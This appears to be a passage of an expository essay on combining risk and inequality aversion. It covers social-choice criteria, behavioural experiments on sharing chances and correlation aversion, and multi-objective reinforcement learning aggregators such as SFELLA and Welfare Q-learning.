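The expected equal equivalent assigns no extra value to a fair toss. In *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty*, Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997) argue that neither purely ex ante nor purely ex post evaluation can take account of inequality both before and after the uncertainty resolves, as they wanted to do.

The argument needs only three prospects, structured like D, C and B. D seems better than C because each person's prospects are the same in both, but nobody ends up behind in D. C seems better than B because the final imbalance is the same in both, but people have equal prospects in C. Ex ante evaluation ranks D and C equally, and ex post evaluation ranks C and B equally.

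Ben-Porath and colleagues use a family of scores called min-of-means, which are calculated from the whole table of returns by person and state. The planner has a set of weight tables, each with one weight for every person in every state. She averages the returns using each weight table, and the lowest average is the score.

For example, the Gini score for two people is the lower of the two averages possible with weights 2/3 and 1/3, which is the one that puts 2/3 on the person with less. If the same person must have the larger weight in both states, the minimum expected weighted average is the Gini score of the expected returns. If the assignment can differ between states, the minimum is the expected Gini score. The average of these two scores also belongs to the family, because we get the same value by averaging each pair of weight tables, one from each case, and taking the minimum over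 all the averaged tables.

| Score | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gini | 5 | 3.67 | 3.67 | 5 |
| Gini of expected returns | 5 | 3.67 | 5 | 5 |
| Average of the two | 5 | 3.67 | 4.33 | 5 |

The average ranks D above C and C above B, but not every score in the family does. Suppose the planner adds weight tables that put 60 per cent of the weight on one state, split equally between the people. D's score falls to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.2, while C's stays at 4.33. C now ranks above D because the extra tables make the planner cautious about the worse state.

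### A weighted mixture

Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, derives a mixture of the two evaluations from axioms. If U is the score of a sure return vector, the mixture is

δ U(E[x]) + (1 − δ) E[U(x)]

where δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on equal chances. The next table uses the minimum and the geometric mean for U.

| δ | B, minimum | C, minimum | D, minimum | B, geometric | C, geometric | D, geometric |
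|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| ¼ | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3.5 | 5 |
| ½ | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| ¾ | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Any δ strictly between 0 and 1 ranks D above C and C above B. A planner can find her δ by deciding which sure equal return is as good as C. If she uses the geometric mean and chooses 3.8, her δ is 0.4.

Saito weakens independence so that it applies only when the planner mixes each of two options with the same equal distribution, such as (5, 5) for sure. Such mixing should not change who has the better prospects. He also assumes that one option is at least as good as another if it does at least as well on both chances and results.

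Saito's theorem requires U to be linear along any line that leads to an equal distribution. The minimum and the Gini score have this property, but the geometric mean does not. The point (7, 3), halfway between (9, 1) and (5, 5), has a geometric mean of 4.58, whereas linearity would require 4, the average of the scores at those two points. A planner can still calculate the mixture with the geometric mean, but Saito's axioms do not support using it.

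Saito's main model describes someone with a personal stake in the outcome, such as a man who finds one Super Bowl ticket and could either use it secretly or toss a coin with his brother for it. He values an outcome at his own return, minus α times any amount by which he is behind and β times any amount by which he is ahead. With α = 1 and β = 0.6, he values (9, 1) at 4.2 and (1, 9) at −7. B is then worth 4.2 to him and C is worth 5δ − 1.4(1 − δ), so he prefers the toss only if δ is above 0.875. An impartial planner prefers it for any δ above zero, because she has no personal advantage to give up.

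The mixture has the defects of both its parts. At δ = ½ with the geometric mean, C scores 4. Giving both people a sure 3.8 is better than C's result in each state but scores lower, which violates dominance. If C's returns rise to (9.2, 1.2) or (1.2, 9.2), two risk-neutral people both prefer it to D, but it scores only 4.26, which violates the ex ante Pareto principle. Fleurbaey rejects mixtures for this reason. *Stochastic Expected Inequity-Averse Choice* (2021) reports that random choice based on Saito's model can violate first-order stochastic dominance, the rule against choosing a gamble when another offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level.

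### Counting lost chances as part of the result

Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015), in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, do what Fleurbaey had left undone and add fair chances to the returns. They let a person's welfare in one state depend on what she would have had in the others. In their example, her blended return is

λ × (actual return) + (1 − λ) × (her average return)

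with λ between 0 and 1. One of their criteria then reduces, in its simplest case, to the expected geometric mean of the blended returns. At λ = ½, B stays at (9, 1). C becomes (7, 3) or (3, 7), and D becomes (7, 7) or (3, 3). The scores are 3 for B, 4.58 for C and 5 for D.

This planner can prefer C to B without violating dominance as she understands it. She considers (9, 1) better after a fair toss than without one, so for her C is better than B in each state.

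Separability remains a problem. Fleurbaey and colleagues consider two requirements about people who face no risk and are unaffected by a choice:

- their level should not influence the choice;
- if everyone else shares an equal risk, the planner should choose as she would if the whole society shared it.

The blended geometric mean meets the first requirement but violates the second. Fleurbaey and colleagues prove that, given their other axioms, the two requirements imply a plain sum over people and states. If the planner also follows people's own judgement of equal risks, each person's terms in that sum reduce to a function of her ex ante utility. C and D then tie again, because only people's prospects count. Letting welfare depend on lost chances therefore allows a criterion to respect fair chances, but does not remove the conflict over balanced results.

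In *Accounting for ex ante fairness in ex post welfare assessment*, a workshop presentation of work in progress, Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022) adjust the equal equivalent in each state for inequality in people's prospects. One formula multiplies the equal equivalent by an index that is 1 when all average returns are equal and lower otherwise. Another gives more weight within each state to people with lower average returns. The table uses logarithms for the curved functions in both formulas, and its last row uses weights inversely proportional to average returns.

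| Score | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected geometric mean | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Blended returns, λ = ½ | 5 | 3 | 4.58 | 5 |
| Equal equivalent times equality of prospects | 5 | 2.24 | 3 | 5 |
| More weight on worse prospects | 5 | 1.25 | 3 | 5 |

With blended returns, the fair toss raises C, while both newer formulas lower B because its prospects are unequal. The newer formulas differ when results are equal but prospects were not. Suppose one person's average return was 9 and the other's was 1, and both get 5 in the state that occurs. With the averages held fixed, the weighting formula ranks (4, 6) above (5, 5) because it compensates the person who had the worse prospects, while the multiplying formula ranks (5, 5) higher. Bardier and colleagues say that their fairness principles do not yet narrow the choice to a few simple families.

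### A new puzzle

The criteria above are harder to apply when people's attitudes to risk differ. *Fair management of social risk* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2016) extends the expected equal equivalent to this case. The planner again replaces each state's distribution with an equally good equal one, so everybody faces the same hypothetical gamble. If she follows expected utility, her score is a weighted sum of people's expected utilities for that gamble. Suppose the farmer has logarithmic utility and the fisher is risk-neutral. D is as good as a sure 3 for the farmer and a sure 5 for the fisher. If both utility functions are scaled to equal 0 at a return of 1 and 1 at a return of 9, a planner who weights them equally judges D as good as a sure 3.98 for both.

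Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, then found a difficulty that arises even when judging how well off a single person is. They show that no ranking can satisfy all of these principles:

- *Dominance*: somebody who is at least as well off as another person in every state is at least as well off overall.
- *Pareto*: for a person with a given attitude to risk, the ranking of prospects follows her own.
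- *Irrelevance of risk attitudes*: when there is no risk, a person's attitude to risk makes no difference to how well off she is.

The irrelevance principle, dominance and Pareto can conflict when people differ in their attitudes to risk. Suppose a risk-neutral person and a person with logarithmic utility each face an even chance of 9 or 1. They have the same return in each state, so they are equally well off in each state by the irrelevance principle, and equally well off overall by dominance. They would also be equally well off with a sure 5. The risk-neutral person finds the gamble as good as a sure 5, so it must be as good as a sure 5 for the other person too. But the person with logarithmic utility prefers the sure 5, and Pareto requires the ranking to agree with her.

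Dropping dominance leads to judging people by their certainty equivalents. In an example from Fleurbaey and Zuber, a person with square-root utility has an even chance of an income of 10,000 or 40,000. Her certainty equivalent is 22,500, because she values the gamble as much as a sure income of that amount. A risk-neutral person with an even chance of 9,000 or 37,000 has a certainty equivalent of 23,000, so he counts as better off, although he will be poorer than her in either state. By the same standard, it could be right to charge future people for an education programme that makes them less risk-averse, even though they are certain to end up worse off.

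If the planner weakens Pareto, she can apply a standard utility function to everyone who ranks sure outcomes the same way, but this disregards their actual attitudes to risk. If she gives up the irrelevance principle instead, two people with the same sure income may not be equally well off. Fleurbaey and Zuber consider both options reasonable and find giving up dominance the least attractive.

The puzzle also affects the expected equal equivalent. A risk-neutral population finds D as good as A, while a population with logarithmic utility prefers A. If the planner ignores risk attitudes when she ranks sure distributions, the results of D and of A in each state are equally good for both populations, and she faces the same contradiction as before. Her method works for a population with fixed attitudes to risk, but not for comparing policies that might change those attitudes or populations whose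 attitudes differ.

### Four tests

If a criterion treats people alike, independence rules out preferring C to B, and the ex ante Pareto principle rules out preferring D to C. Such a criterion can therefore pass at most two of the four tests below. The table assumes that people are risk-neutral and that the planner gives them equal weight.

| Criterion | Independence | Ex ante Pareto | C over B | D over C |
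|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected sum of utilities | Yes | Yes | No, tie | No, tie |
| Expected log-sum | Yes | No | No, tie | No, tie |
| SER with the geometric mean | No | Yes | Yes | No, tie |
| Expected equal equivalent (geometric mean) | Yes | No | No, tie | Yes |
| Average of the two Gini scores | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Weighted mixture, 0 < δ < 1 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Blended returns, 0 < λ < 1 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
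| Equal equivalent adjusted for prospects | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The last four criteria give the full ranking of D, C and B, but fail both of Harsanyi's requirements. Independence here concerns gambles over the returns themselves. Someone who counts a fair toss as part of the outcome can say that the blended score meets a weaker version of independence.

The Pareto principle and the preference for C over B are much less compelling for a manager whose objectives are irrigation and fish stocks. The expected geometric mean passes the other two tests, independence and the preference for D over C. But Fleurbaey could leave out further risk aversion because people's utilities already included their own, and irrigation and fish stocks have no risk aversion to include. The manager therefore still has to choose an outer function, and one more concave than the logarithm would rank C above D again.

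## How do people choose when the two aversions conflict?

The two aversions conflict in the choice between C and D. Someone who dislikes uneven results more than risk prefers D, and someone who dislikes risk more prefers C. Most of the experiments below don't offer this choice directly. Some measure each aversion in a separate task, and others change the correlation between two results to see whether behaviour changes.

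### Choosing a gamble and choosing a society

Researchers can measure inequality aversion by asking people which of two societies they would rather live in. If respondents could end up in any position, their answers reflect both risk aversion and inequality aversion. Suppose a participant has an equal chance of either income in a society with incomes of 9 and 1, and finds it as good as a society where both people have 3. Logarithmic utility would explain this without any dislike of inequality. So would risk neutrality combined with a strong dislike of inequality. To separate the two, the experimenter can also offer her a private gamble with equal chances of 9 and 1. If she finds that gamble as good as a sure 4, risk aversion explains the drop from the average of 5 to 4, and inequality aversion explains the drop from 4 to 3.

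Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson-Stenman (2005), in *Are People Inequality-Averse, or Just Risk-Averse?*, measured risk aversion and inequality aversion through choices among imagined societies and lotteries. The median relative risk aversion was between 2 and 3, which makes an even chance of 9 or 1 as good as a sure amount between 1.8 and 1.4. On the veil-of-ignorance argument, the same number would also measure inequality aversion. But most people would also pay to live in a more equal society even when they were sure of their own income. Insurance can't explain that choice, so most people seem to be averse to both risk and inequality. Women and left-wing voters were more averse to both than other people.

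The choices were hypothetical, so nobody lost money by favouring equality. A person might also pay to live in a more equal society for selfish reasons, such as lower crime. An outside judge whose own income doesn't depend on the choice has no such reasons and faces no risk, but she also loses nothing by favouring equality. The 2025 study of life satisfaction described earlier found a median aversion to personal risk close to the range that Carlsson and colleagues report, but it measured aversion to risk in life satisfaction, not income, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

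### Giving away chances

Experiments with real money often use the dictator game, in which one participant divides something between herself and a passive receiver. Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2012), in *Dictating the Risk*, recruited 152 undergraduates at the University of Maryland and made half of them givers. Each giver divided 100 tokens in every task, and one randomly chosen task determined the payment. In the five tasks below, a token was worth ten cents on average to whoever held it.

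| Giver's tokens | Receiver's tokens | Mean gift | Gave nothing | Gave exactly half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Money | 21.08 | 50% | 22% |
| Money | Chance of $10 | 15.57 | 49% | 12% |
| Money | Chance of $5 | 15.44 | 39% | 12% |
| Chance of $10 | Chance of $10, and exactly one person wins | 18.24 | 57% | 16% |
| Chance of $10 | Chance of $10, with independent draws | 16.30 | 54% | 16% |

When exactly one person wins, no gift can make the final results more equal. A giver who cares only about results, and would rather win than see the receiver win, should therefore keep every token. But 33 of the 76 givers gave something, and the average gift cost $1.82 in expected earnings. Twelve of them gave half, which equalised the chances and cost them $5 in expected earnings. When the gift was money, it also made the final results more equal, but the average gift was only slightly higher, at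 $2.11, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Brock and colleagues also worked out what a mixture like Saito's predicts for the task with one winner. Let γ be the weight on final results, α the giver's dislike of being behind and β her dislike of being ahead. She shares the chances only if

β ≥ (1 + γα) / (2 − γ)

and then she gives exactly half. The same condition applies to Saito's man with the Super Bowl ticket. Among the 33 people who gave, however, only 12 gave half, while about 15 gave less and the rest gave more. The mixture can explain why people share chances, but in this linear form it does badly on how much they share.

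In a sixth task, both people's average earnings stayed at $5 and the giver divided only the risk. At one extreme, she had a sure $5 and the receiver had an even chance of $10 or nothing; at the other, their positions were reversed. In the middle, each had an independent even chance of $2.50 or $7.50. Seventeen givers chose the exact middle, and twelve took all the risk themselves. People who had given more money tended to choose closer to the middle, which Brock and colleagues interpret as a wish for equal chances. But the middle also cuts the average gap between the final amounts from $5 to $2.50, so someone who cared only about the final amounts could choose it too.

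### Did the givers also care about results?

Brock and colleagues concluded that both chances and results matter. Their main evidence is that people gave less when the receiver's tokens were lottery tickets and their own were money than when both were money, although the expected amounts were the same.

Krawczyk and Le Lec (2016) offer two other explanations in *Dictating the Risk*, a comment on the study. One is risk aversion. If the receiver values a 1 per cent chance of $10 at less than ten cents, a gift does less good, so even a giver who thinks only about prospects may give less.

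The other possible explanation is that givers could hide how little they gave. Receivers learned only what they had earned, so a gift of 40 tokens in the money task showed up as $4, while a receiver who won nothing after the same gift of lottery tickets could put it down to bad luck. The task with a $5 prize offers some support for this explanation. A gift of 50 tokens there left both people with $5 for certain, as an even split of money did. Seventeen people split the money evenly, but only nine chose the same result when a smaller gift was harder to detect.

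Krawczyk and Le Lec also note that gifts in the two tasks where both people held lottery tickets did not differ significantly from gifts of money. Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2016) published a reply, and Freundt and Lange (2017) still describe both kinds of fairness as important for giving under risk. On the Maryland data alone, the evidence that people care about fair chances looks much stronger to me than the evidence that they care about fair results.

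### Changing only the correlation

For any given division of the tokens, the last two tasks in the table give each person the same odds and differ only in correlation. Let q be the share of the chances given away, P the prize and u the giver's score for final amounts, her own first. Her expected score with independent draws, minus her expected score with exactly one winner, is

q(1 − q) × [u(P, P) + u(0, 0) − u(P, 0) − u(0, P)]

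The bracket is the four-corner expression from the test for correlation aversion, and it is positive for someone who is correlation-loving. Since q(1 − q) rises until q reaches ½, such a person has a reason to give more under independent draws, up to an even split. Any extra concern for equal chances cancels out, because the odds are the same in both tasks. So giving more under independent draws suggests correlation loving, and giving less suggests correlation aversion.

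In Maryland the average gift was slightly but not significantly smaller with independent draws. Krawczyk and Le Lec (2010), in *‘Give me a chance!’ An experiment in social decision under risk*, found larger gifts with independent draws. The full paper, reprinted in Le Lec's *Essais en économie expérimentale et comportementale* (2019), describes 128 participants, mostly undergraduates at the University of Amsterdam. Givers divided ten tokens in each of nine tasks, one of which counted for payment. Receivers learned the giver's decision in that task, which made it harder for givers to blame the lottery for a poor outcome.

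The clearest results come from the tasks with a €20 prize for each person, where a token was worth €2 on average. These results cover the 35 givers who gave away at least one token in the tasks where the money was certain.

| Form of the tokens | Mean gift (of 10 tokens) | Expected cost to the giver |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 2.43 | €4.86 |
| Independent chances | 1.98 | €3.96 |
| Chances with exactly one winner | 1.34 | €2.68 |

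These givers gave up €2.68 to improve the receiver's chances when the results were bound to be unequal, and €1.28 more when both could win. Someone who cares about chances and is also correlation-loving would show this pattern. The difference between the two lotteries was only just significant (p = 0.05), and when the two prizes were unequal, only some of the comparisons between tasks were significant.

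The averages also hide differences between people. Krawczyk and Le Lec classified 32 per cent of the 35 as caring only about chances and 15 per cent as caring only about results, while 25 per cent fitted both descriptions and 28 per cent fitted neither. Some may have given a token or two to make a good impression, which would explain small gifts even when only one person could win. About half of all givers were entirely selfish, so their choices provide no evidence about either kind of fairness.

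A person's attitude to risk can also depend on how well the other person is already doing. In *Sharing or gambling?*, participants chose between splitting a prize with someone and letting a random device give all of it to one of them. A 2013 draft by Kocher, Krawczyk and Le Lec described participants as relatively risk-seeking when they were behind and risk-averse when they were ahead. The published version, by Grimm, Kocher and colleagues (2020), compared these choices with the same decision made alone. People took more risk than they did alone when they were behind, but their attitude changed little or not at all when they were ahead.

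A simple dislike of gaps doesn't predict that people will gamble more when they are behind. Suppose the other person is already 20 ahead and the prize is 10. Splitting the prize leaves a gap of 20, and gambling for it leaves a gap of 10 or 30, which also averages 20. People who gamble more in this position must value the chance to catch up more than they fear falling further behind. An experimenter who measures risk aversion in private and then applies that measure to a choice involving someone else could therefore mistake this effect for a low aversion to inequality.

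### Payments at different dates

The two aversions can also conflict when the objectives are amounts of money that one person receives at different dates. Option B then pays 9 now and 1 later, while D pays either 9 on both dates or 1 on both dates. In this case, imbalance aversion is a preference for even payments over time.

Economists usually add up utility over dates, discounting later ones. If u(x) is x^(1−r)/(1 − r), the single number r sets both attitudes. The person's relative risk aversion is r, and her elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily she moves money between dates when the reward for waiting changes, is 1/r. This is the additive form again, in which a low payment counts equally whether it comes from an unlucky state or a lean year.

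People seem to shift little consumption between periods, which suggests a low elasticity of substitution between periods. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2016), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion*, point out that under additive utility this implies absurdly high risk aversion. An elasticity of 0.1, for example, would imply r = 10, and an even chance of 9 or 1 would then be as good as a sure 1.08.

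To break the link, they raise the discounted sum of utilities to the power 1 − η and divide by 1 − η, for η other than 1. If we ignore discounting, this is a power mean with imbalance aversion r and an outer function with relative risk aversion

R = r + η(1 − r)

When r is below 1, a positive η makes R larger than r, which is the condition for correlation aversion. If r and η are both ½, B and C are as good as a sure 4 on each date, but D is only as good as a sure 3.48 on each date.

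In the experiment, a representative sample of adult Danes chose between lotteries paid today, between smaller payments sooner and larger ones later, and between lotteries that paid on two dates. The 40 choices between two-date lotteries took the following form, where L is a larger amount and S a smaller one.

| Lottery | With probability p | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| First | L sooner, S later | S sooner, L later |
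| Second | L on both dates | S on both dates |

The probability p rose from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Under additive expected utility, the second lottery is better exactly when p is above ½, whatever the discount rate and the curvature of u. Someone who follows expected utility and still chooses the first lottery at p = 0.6 is therefore correlation-averse. Estimating the strength of this aversion requires the other two groups of choices. The 2018 paper concludes that the participants were correlation-averse and that additive utility does not describe their preferences over time.

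This design does not cleanly separate money from consumption. A participant who can save and borrow freely doesn't need smooth payments, because she can smooth her spending herself. She would then care mainly about the total, which is uncertain only under D, so ordinary risk aversion alone would make her prefer C. Andersen and colleagues assume that participants lacked access to perfect capital markets.

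Goods that are harder to exchange avoid some of this problem. Andersen and colleagues describe a 1980 experiment by Detlof von Winterfeldt, in which 18 people chose between lotteries over gasoline and ground beef. One lottery gave an even chance of getting both 16 gallons of gasoline and 10 pounds of beef or getting nothing. Another gave either the gasoline or the beef, with equal probability. All but two participants were clearly averse to all-or-nothing lotteries. This aversion seemed unrelated to their risk aversion over a single good, which fits the earlier result that correlation aversion depends on how R compares with θ, not on R alone.

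### Correlation aversion without expected utility

Rohde and Yu (2022), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, measured attitudes to correlation without assuming a particular utility function. Each participant stated the sure immediate payment that was as good as each of several lotteries. The lotteries paid a high or a low amount, with even odds, on each of two dates, and the two payments were perfectly positively correlated, independent or perfectly negatively correlated. Because participants did not compare the lotteries directly, the correlation was less conspicuous than in a choice between C and D.

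On average, people valued negative correlation most and positive correlation least. But depending on the measure, 21 to 31 per cent were correlation-seeking and 29 to 46 per cent were neutral. Neither how the experimenters framed the lotteries nor when the uncertainty resolved had a detectable effect on how correlation-averse people were.

Most participants had different attitudes to positive and negative correlation, which conflicts with expected utility. Expected utility is linear in the correlation, so someone who dislikes a rise from −1 to 0 must also dislike a rise from 0 to 1. Rohde and Yu show that the two attitudes can differ if people distort probabilities, even when they simply add up utility over dates.

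Buchak's rule, which squares the chance of each further gain, gives an example. Suppose utility equals money and there is no discounting. Under C the total is a sure 10, worth 5 on each date. With independent payments, the total is at least 2, reaches 10 with probability ¾ and reaches 18 with probability ¼, so its value is

2 + (9/16 × 8) + (1/16 × 8) = 7

or 3.5 on each date. Under D the value is 2 + ¼ × 16 = 6, or 3 on each date. This person loses 1.5 per date when the correlation rises from −1 to 0, but only 0.5 when it rises from 0 to 1. She is correlation-averse although her utility function is a straight line, so an analyst who assumed expected utility would wrongly conclude that it was curved.

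## What do learning agents with concave aggregators do?

A learning agent's behaviour depends on both its aggregator and the point at which its algorithm averages. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, tested several concave aggregators in small grid worlds. They wanted an agent that avoids large losses on every objective but still responds to gains.

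Their main function, SFELLA (split-function exp-log loss aversion), transforms the return x on each objective and adds up the results:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, and 1 − exp(−x) otherwise

They compare it with MORE (multi-objective reward exponentials), an earlier function by Rolf that adds up −exp(−x) for gains and losses alike. MORE is the exponential sum from the table of scores for the four options.

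| Return x | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFELLA | −6.39 | −1.72 | 0 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| MORE | −7.39 | −2.72 | −1 | −0.37 | −0.0001 |

For losses, MORE and SFELLA differ only by a constant, which doesn't affect rankings. For gains, MORE levels off while SFELLA keeps rising. Starting from zero on two objectives, an agent with SFELLA would accept a loss of 1 on one objective for a gain of 4.6 on the other, and a loss of 2 for a gain of 594. Under MORE, no gain on the other objective can make up for a loss of more than 0.69. Unlike the logarithm, SFELLA is defined for zero and negative returns, but its results still depend on the units.

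### Scores during and after learning

Four of the tasks have two reward signals, one for finishing quickly and one for side effects. A separate performance score, which the agents never see, includes heavy penalties for lasting damage. In Breakable Bottles, for example, an agent has to deliver two bottles and may drop one if it carries both at once. It loses 50 points for each bottle it leaves on the ground.

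Smith and colleagues compared SFELLA with a threshold method that brings the side-effect objective up to a set level before pursuing speed. The table gives average performance scores over 5,000 episodes of learning, and its last two columns give the averages after learning.

| Task | SFELLA | Threshold | Plain sum | SFELLA, after | Threshold, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 6.54 | 1.81 | 1.48 | 36.00 | 36.00 |
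| Unbreakable Bottles | 27.99 | 27.09 | 28.76 | 43.64 | 43.63 |
| Doors | 4.38 | 3.87 | −0.47 | 43.00 | 43.00 |
| Sokoban | −10.29 | 10.76 | −14.97 | 4.36 | 40.00 |

SFELLA learned faster than the threshold method in three tasks, but the two methods performed equally well by the end. The threshold method gives little weight to finishing the job until it has learned to avoid side effects, so its progress sometimes stalled. Faster learning matters if an agent has to learn in the real world, where its early mistakes do damage, but it isn't evidence about the agent's attitude to risk.

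In Sokoban, the agent has to move a box out of its way, and the quickest way to do so is to push the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. SFELLA's average score was 4.36. If every run scored either −4 or 40, about four runs in five ended with the box in the corner. Multiplying the side-effect signal by 10 raised SFELLA's final score to 40. Dividing it by 10 lowered every method's score to −4, including the threshold method's.

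The Doors task shows where this sensitivity to units comes from. An agent that leaves two doors open behind it reaches the goal in six moves and earns 45 for speed and −1 for side effects. Closing the doors takes two more moves and earns 43 and 0. SFELLA scores leaving the doors open at ln 46 + 1 − e = 2.11 and closing them at ln 44 = 3.78. Dividing the side-effect signal by 10 raises the score for leaving them open to 3.72, still just below the score for closing them. Dividing it by 100 raises the score to 3.82, just above it. The trained agents chose the higher-scoring route each time, closing the doors in the first two cases and leaving them open in the third.

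Multiplying the speed signal by 10 or 100 changed nothing, because the logarithm responds to ratios and scaling 45 and 43 equally leaves the first about 5 per cent larger. Before scaling, the careless route already had the higher plain sum, 44 to 43. So SFELLA protects an agent against a designer who overstates gains, but not against one who understates harms.

### Collecting gold

Another test compared SFELLA with MORE. An agent moved between three tiles, which supplied food, drink and gold. Food and drink ran down as the agent acted, but gold never did. When gold was worth 0.1 a step, both agents spent less than 0.1 per cent of their time on the gold tile. Smith and colleagues then raised the value of gold in stages to 1.6.

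When gold was worth 1.6 per step, the SFELLA agent spent 258 of the last 5,000 steps on it and the MORE agent spent 40, which yielded about 413 and 64 units. (The paper gives 413.4 as the difference between the agents, but that is what 258.4 steps at 1.6 would yield.) The SFELLA agent ended with slightly less food and drink than the MORE agent. The MORE agent visited the gold most often when it was worth between 0.2 and 0.4, and less often at higher values, because a few visits then gave it nearly all the satisfaction possible under MORE.

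SFELLA did better here if the gold stands for something people want more of, because MORE misses an opportunity. But if the gold is a badly specified reward that the agent can collect without limit, MORE's indifference is a safeguard.

### Averages hide risk

The four tasks with side effects involved little randomness, mainly from dropped bottles. The algorithm would also have averaged out most of the risk before applying the aggregator f. These agents use Q-learning, which estimates the total reward still to come for each action in each situation. This estimate, called a Q-value, is a vector when there are several objectives. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the next situation, so with enough experience the Q-value approaches an average. Smith and colleagues apply f to these Q-values.

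Suppose an agent must choose between option A, a sure (5, 5), and option D, an even chance of (9, 9) or (1, 1). Both have Q-values of (5, 5), so SFELLA scores both at 2 ln 6 = 3.58 and the agent is indifferent. If the agent transformed each possible outcome before averaging, D would score 3.00. The concave function makes the agent avoid imbalance between average returns (option B scores 3.00), but it doesn't make the agent avoid risk.

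The difference is large for rare disasters. A 1 per cent chance of losing 10 has a Q-value of −0.1, and applying SFELLA to that Q-value gives a penalty of 0.105. Applying SFELLA to the outcomes before averaging gives an expected penalty of 220, about 2,000 times as much. A designer who chose an exponential penalty to keep an agent away from rare disasters would get almost none of that protection by applying it to Q-values.

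### What ex post evaluation requires

An agent that follows ESR has to remember what it has earned so far, just as the cook has to know how many fish are already in hand. This also changes how the agent calculates the value of each choice.

In standard reinforcement learning, the Bellman equation defines the value of a situation as the highest available sum of the next reward and the value of the situation that follows. This fails for a non-linear aggregator W because the value of future rewards depends on past ones. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can earn a further (1, 1) or (10, 0). If the agent has earned nothing so far, (1, 1) gives the higher Nash product, 1 rather than 0. If it has already earned (0, 10), the totals are (1, 11) and (10, 10), so (10, 0) gives the higher product, 100 rather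 than 11.

Peng, Tian and Fain therefore make value depend on the situation s, the vector R of rewards earned so far and the number of steps t remaining. Without discounting, their equation is

V(s, R, t) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, R + r(s, a), t − 1)

with V(s, R, 0) = W(R). The aggregator appears only at the end, when R is the complete return. Before that, the agent averages numbers that already include the effect of W, so risk and imbalance both count.

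This method needs a much larger table. Peng, Tian and Fain round R down to a grid to keep the table finite. With ten steps, rewards of at most 1 and a grid spacing of 0.1, each objective has 101 levels. Two objectives need about 10,000 combinations for each situation and time, and five need about 10 billion. Their guarantee also requires W to be smooth, so that a small rounding error in R cannot change the score much. The logarithm does not meet this condition near zero.

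Peng, Pauwels and Baier (2025), in *Multi-Objective Utility Actor Critic with Utility Critic for Nonlinear Utility Function*, put the same idea in a form that is easy to program. They treat s and R together as the state and give the agent no reward until the episode ends, when it receives W(R). The problem now has a single reward signal, and the ordinary Bellman equation holds again. But the agent has to work out which of its many actions led to a reward that arrives only at the end.

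Expected Utility Policy Gradient (EUPG), an early ESR algorithm by Roijers and colleagues, credits every action in an episode with the episode's final score, so its learning signal is noisy. Peng, Pauwels and Baier instead train a second network to predict the final score from s and R, and compare results with that prediction. Their agent did better than EUPG on several small benchmarks.

An agent can also learn the whole distribution of returns for each action. It can then add R to every possible future return, apply W to each total and average the scores. The distribution must be joint, because separate distributions for each objective would be identical for C and D. *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks* (Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues) does this with a grid of possible return vectors. In a fruit-picking task with two objectives and the product as aggregator, the method's best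 policy scored 0.36, while EUPG scored 0.30 with twice as much experience.

This grid also grows exponentially with the number of objectives. If each objective has 11 levels, an agent must learn 121 probabilities per action for two objectives and about 1.8 million for six.

### How hard is expected Nash welfare?

Larger computers won't remove the difficulty in general. Fan and colleagues prove that maximising the expected geometric mean is hard even approximately, including when nothing in the environment is random. For some constant factor above 1, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a policy within that factor of the best one unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

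The proof turns a known hard problem, allocating indivisible goods fairly among users, into a reinforcement learning task. At each step, the agent chooses who gets the next good. An agent that could solve every such task could also find the fairest division. For example, three goods worth 4, 3 and 3 to each of two users are best divided into 4 and 6, for a geometric mean of 4.90. With many users and goods, there are far too many divisions to check.

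The same problem is easy under SER. An agent that tosses a coin for the whole set gives each user an average of 5, which SER scores at 5. By randomizing, the agent can split indivisible goods in expectation, and an efficient algorithm can find the best split. The efficient approximation for ESR by Peng, Tian and Fain is consistent with the hardness result because it applies to a fixed number of objectives, while the number of users in the hardness proof can grow.

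Fan and colleagues also offer a practical algorithm, Welfare Q-learning. It stores a vector of future rewards for each action and picks the action with the highest W of past rewards plus that vector. When it updates these vectors, it assumes the agent will later pursue the future with the highest welfare. They prove the algorithm converges, and in two simulated environments it outperformed weighted sums and a version that ignored past rewards.

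Convergence doesn't guarantee the best policy, though. Suppose an agent can earn (0, 10), wait one step, and then choose between (1, 1) and (10, 0). Counting only future rewards, (1, 1) has the higher product, so the table records (1, 11) for this path, with a product of 11. If the agent could instead take (4, 4) at the start, with a product of 16, it would do so and miss the (10, 10) available on the first path.

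Welfare Q-learning can also fail when outcomes depend on chance. Chouaki and colleagues tested it on a small task that, according to their diagram, offers either a sure (3, 3) or a 50/50 gamble between (10, 0) and (0, 10). Under ESR with the product, the sure option scores 9 and the gamble scores 0. EUPG and their own algorithm found the sure option, but Welfare Q-learning did not, probably because its table stores the gamble's average, (5, 5), which has a product of 25. Fan and colleagues set out to maximise ESR, but a table of averages makes the agent maximise SER instead whenever the chance event is still to come.

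### When averaging first goes wrong

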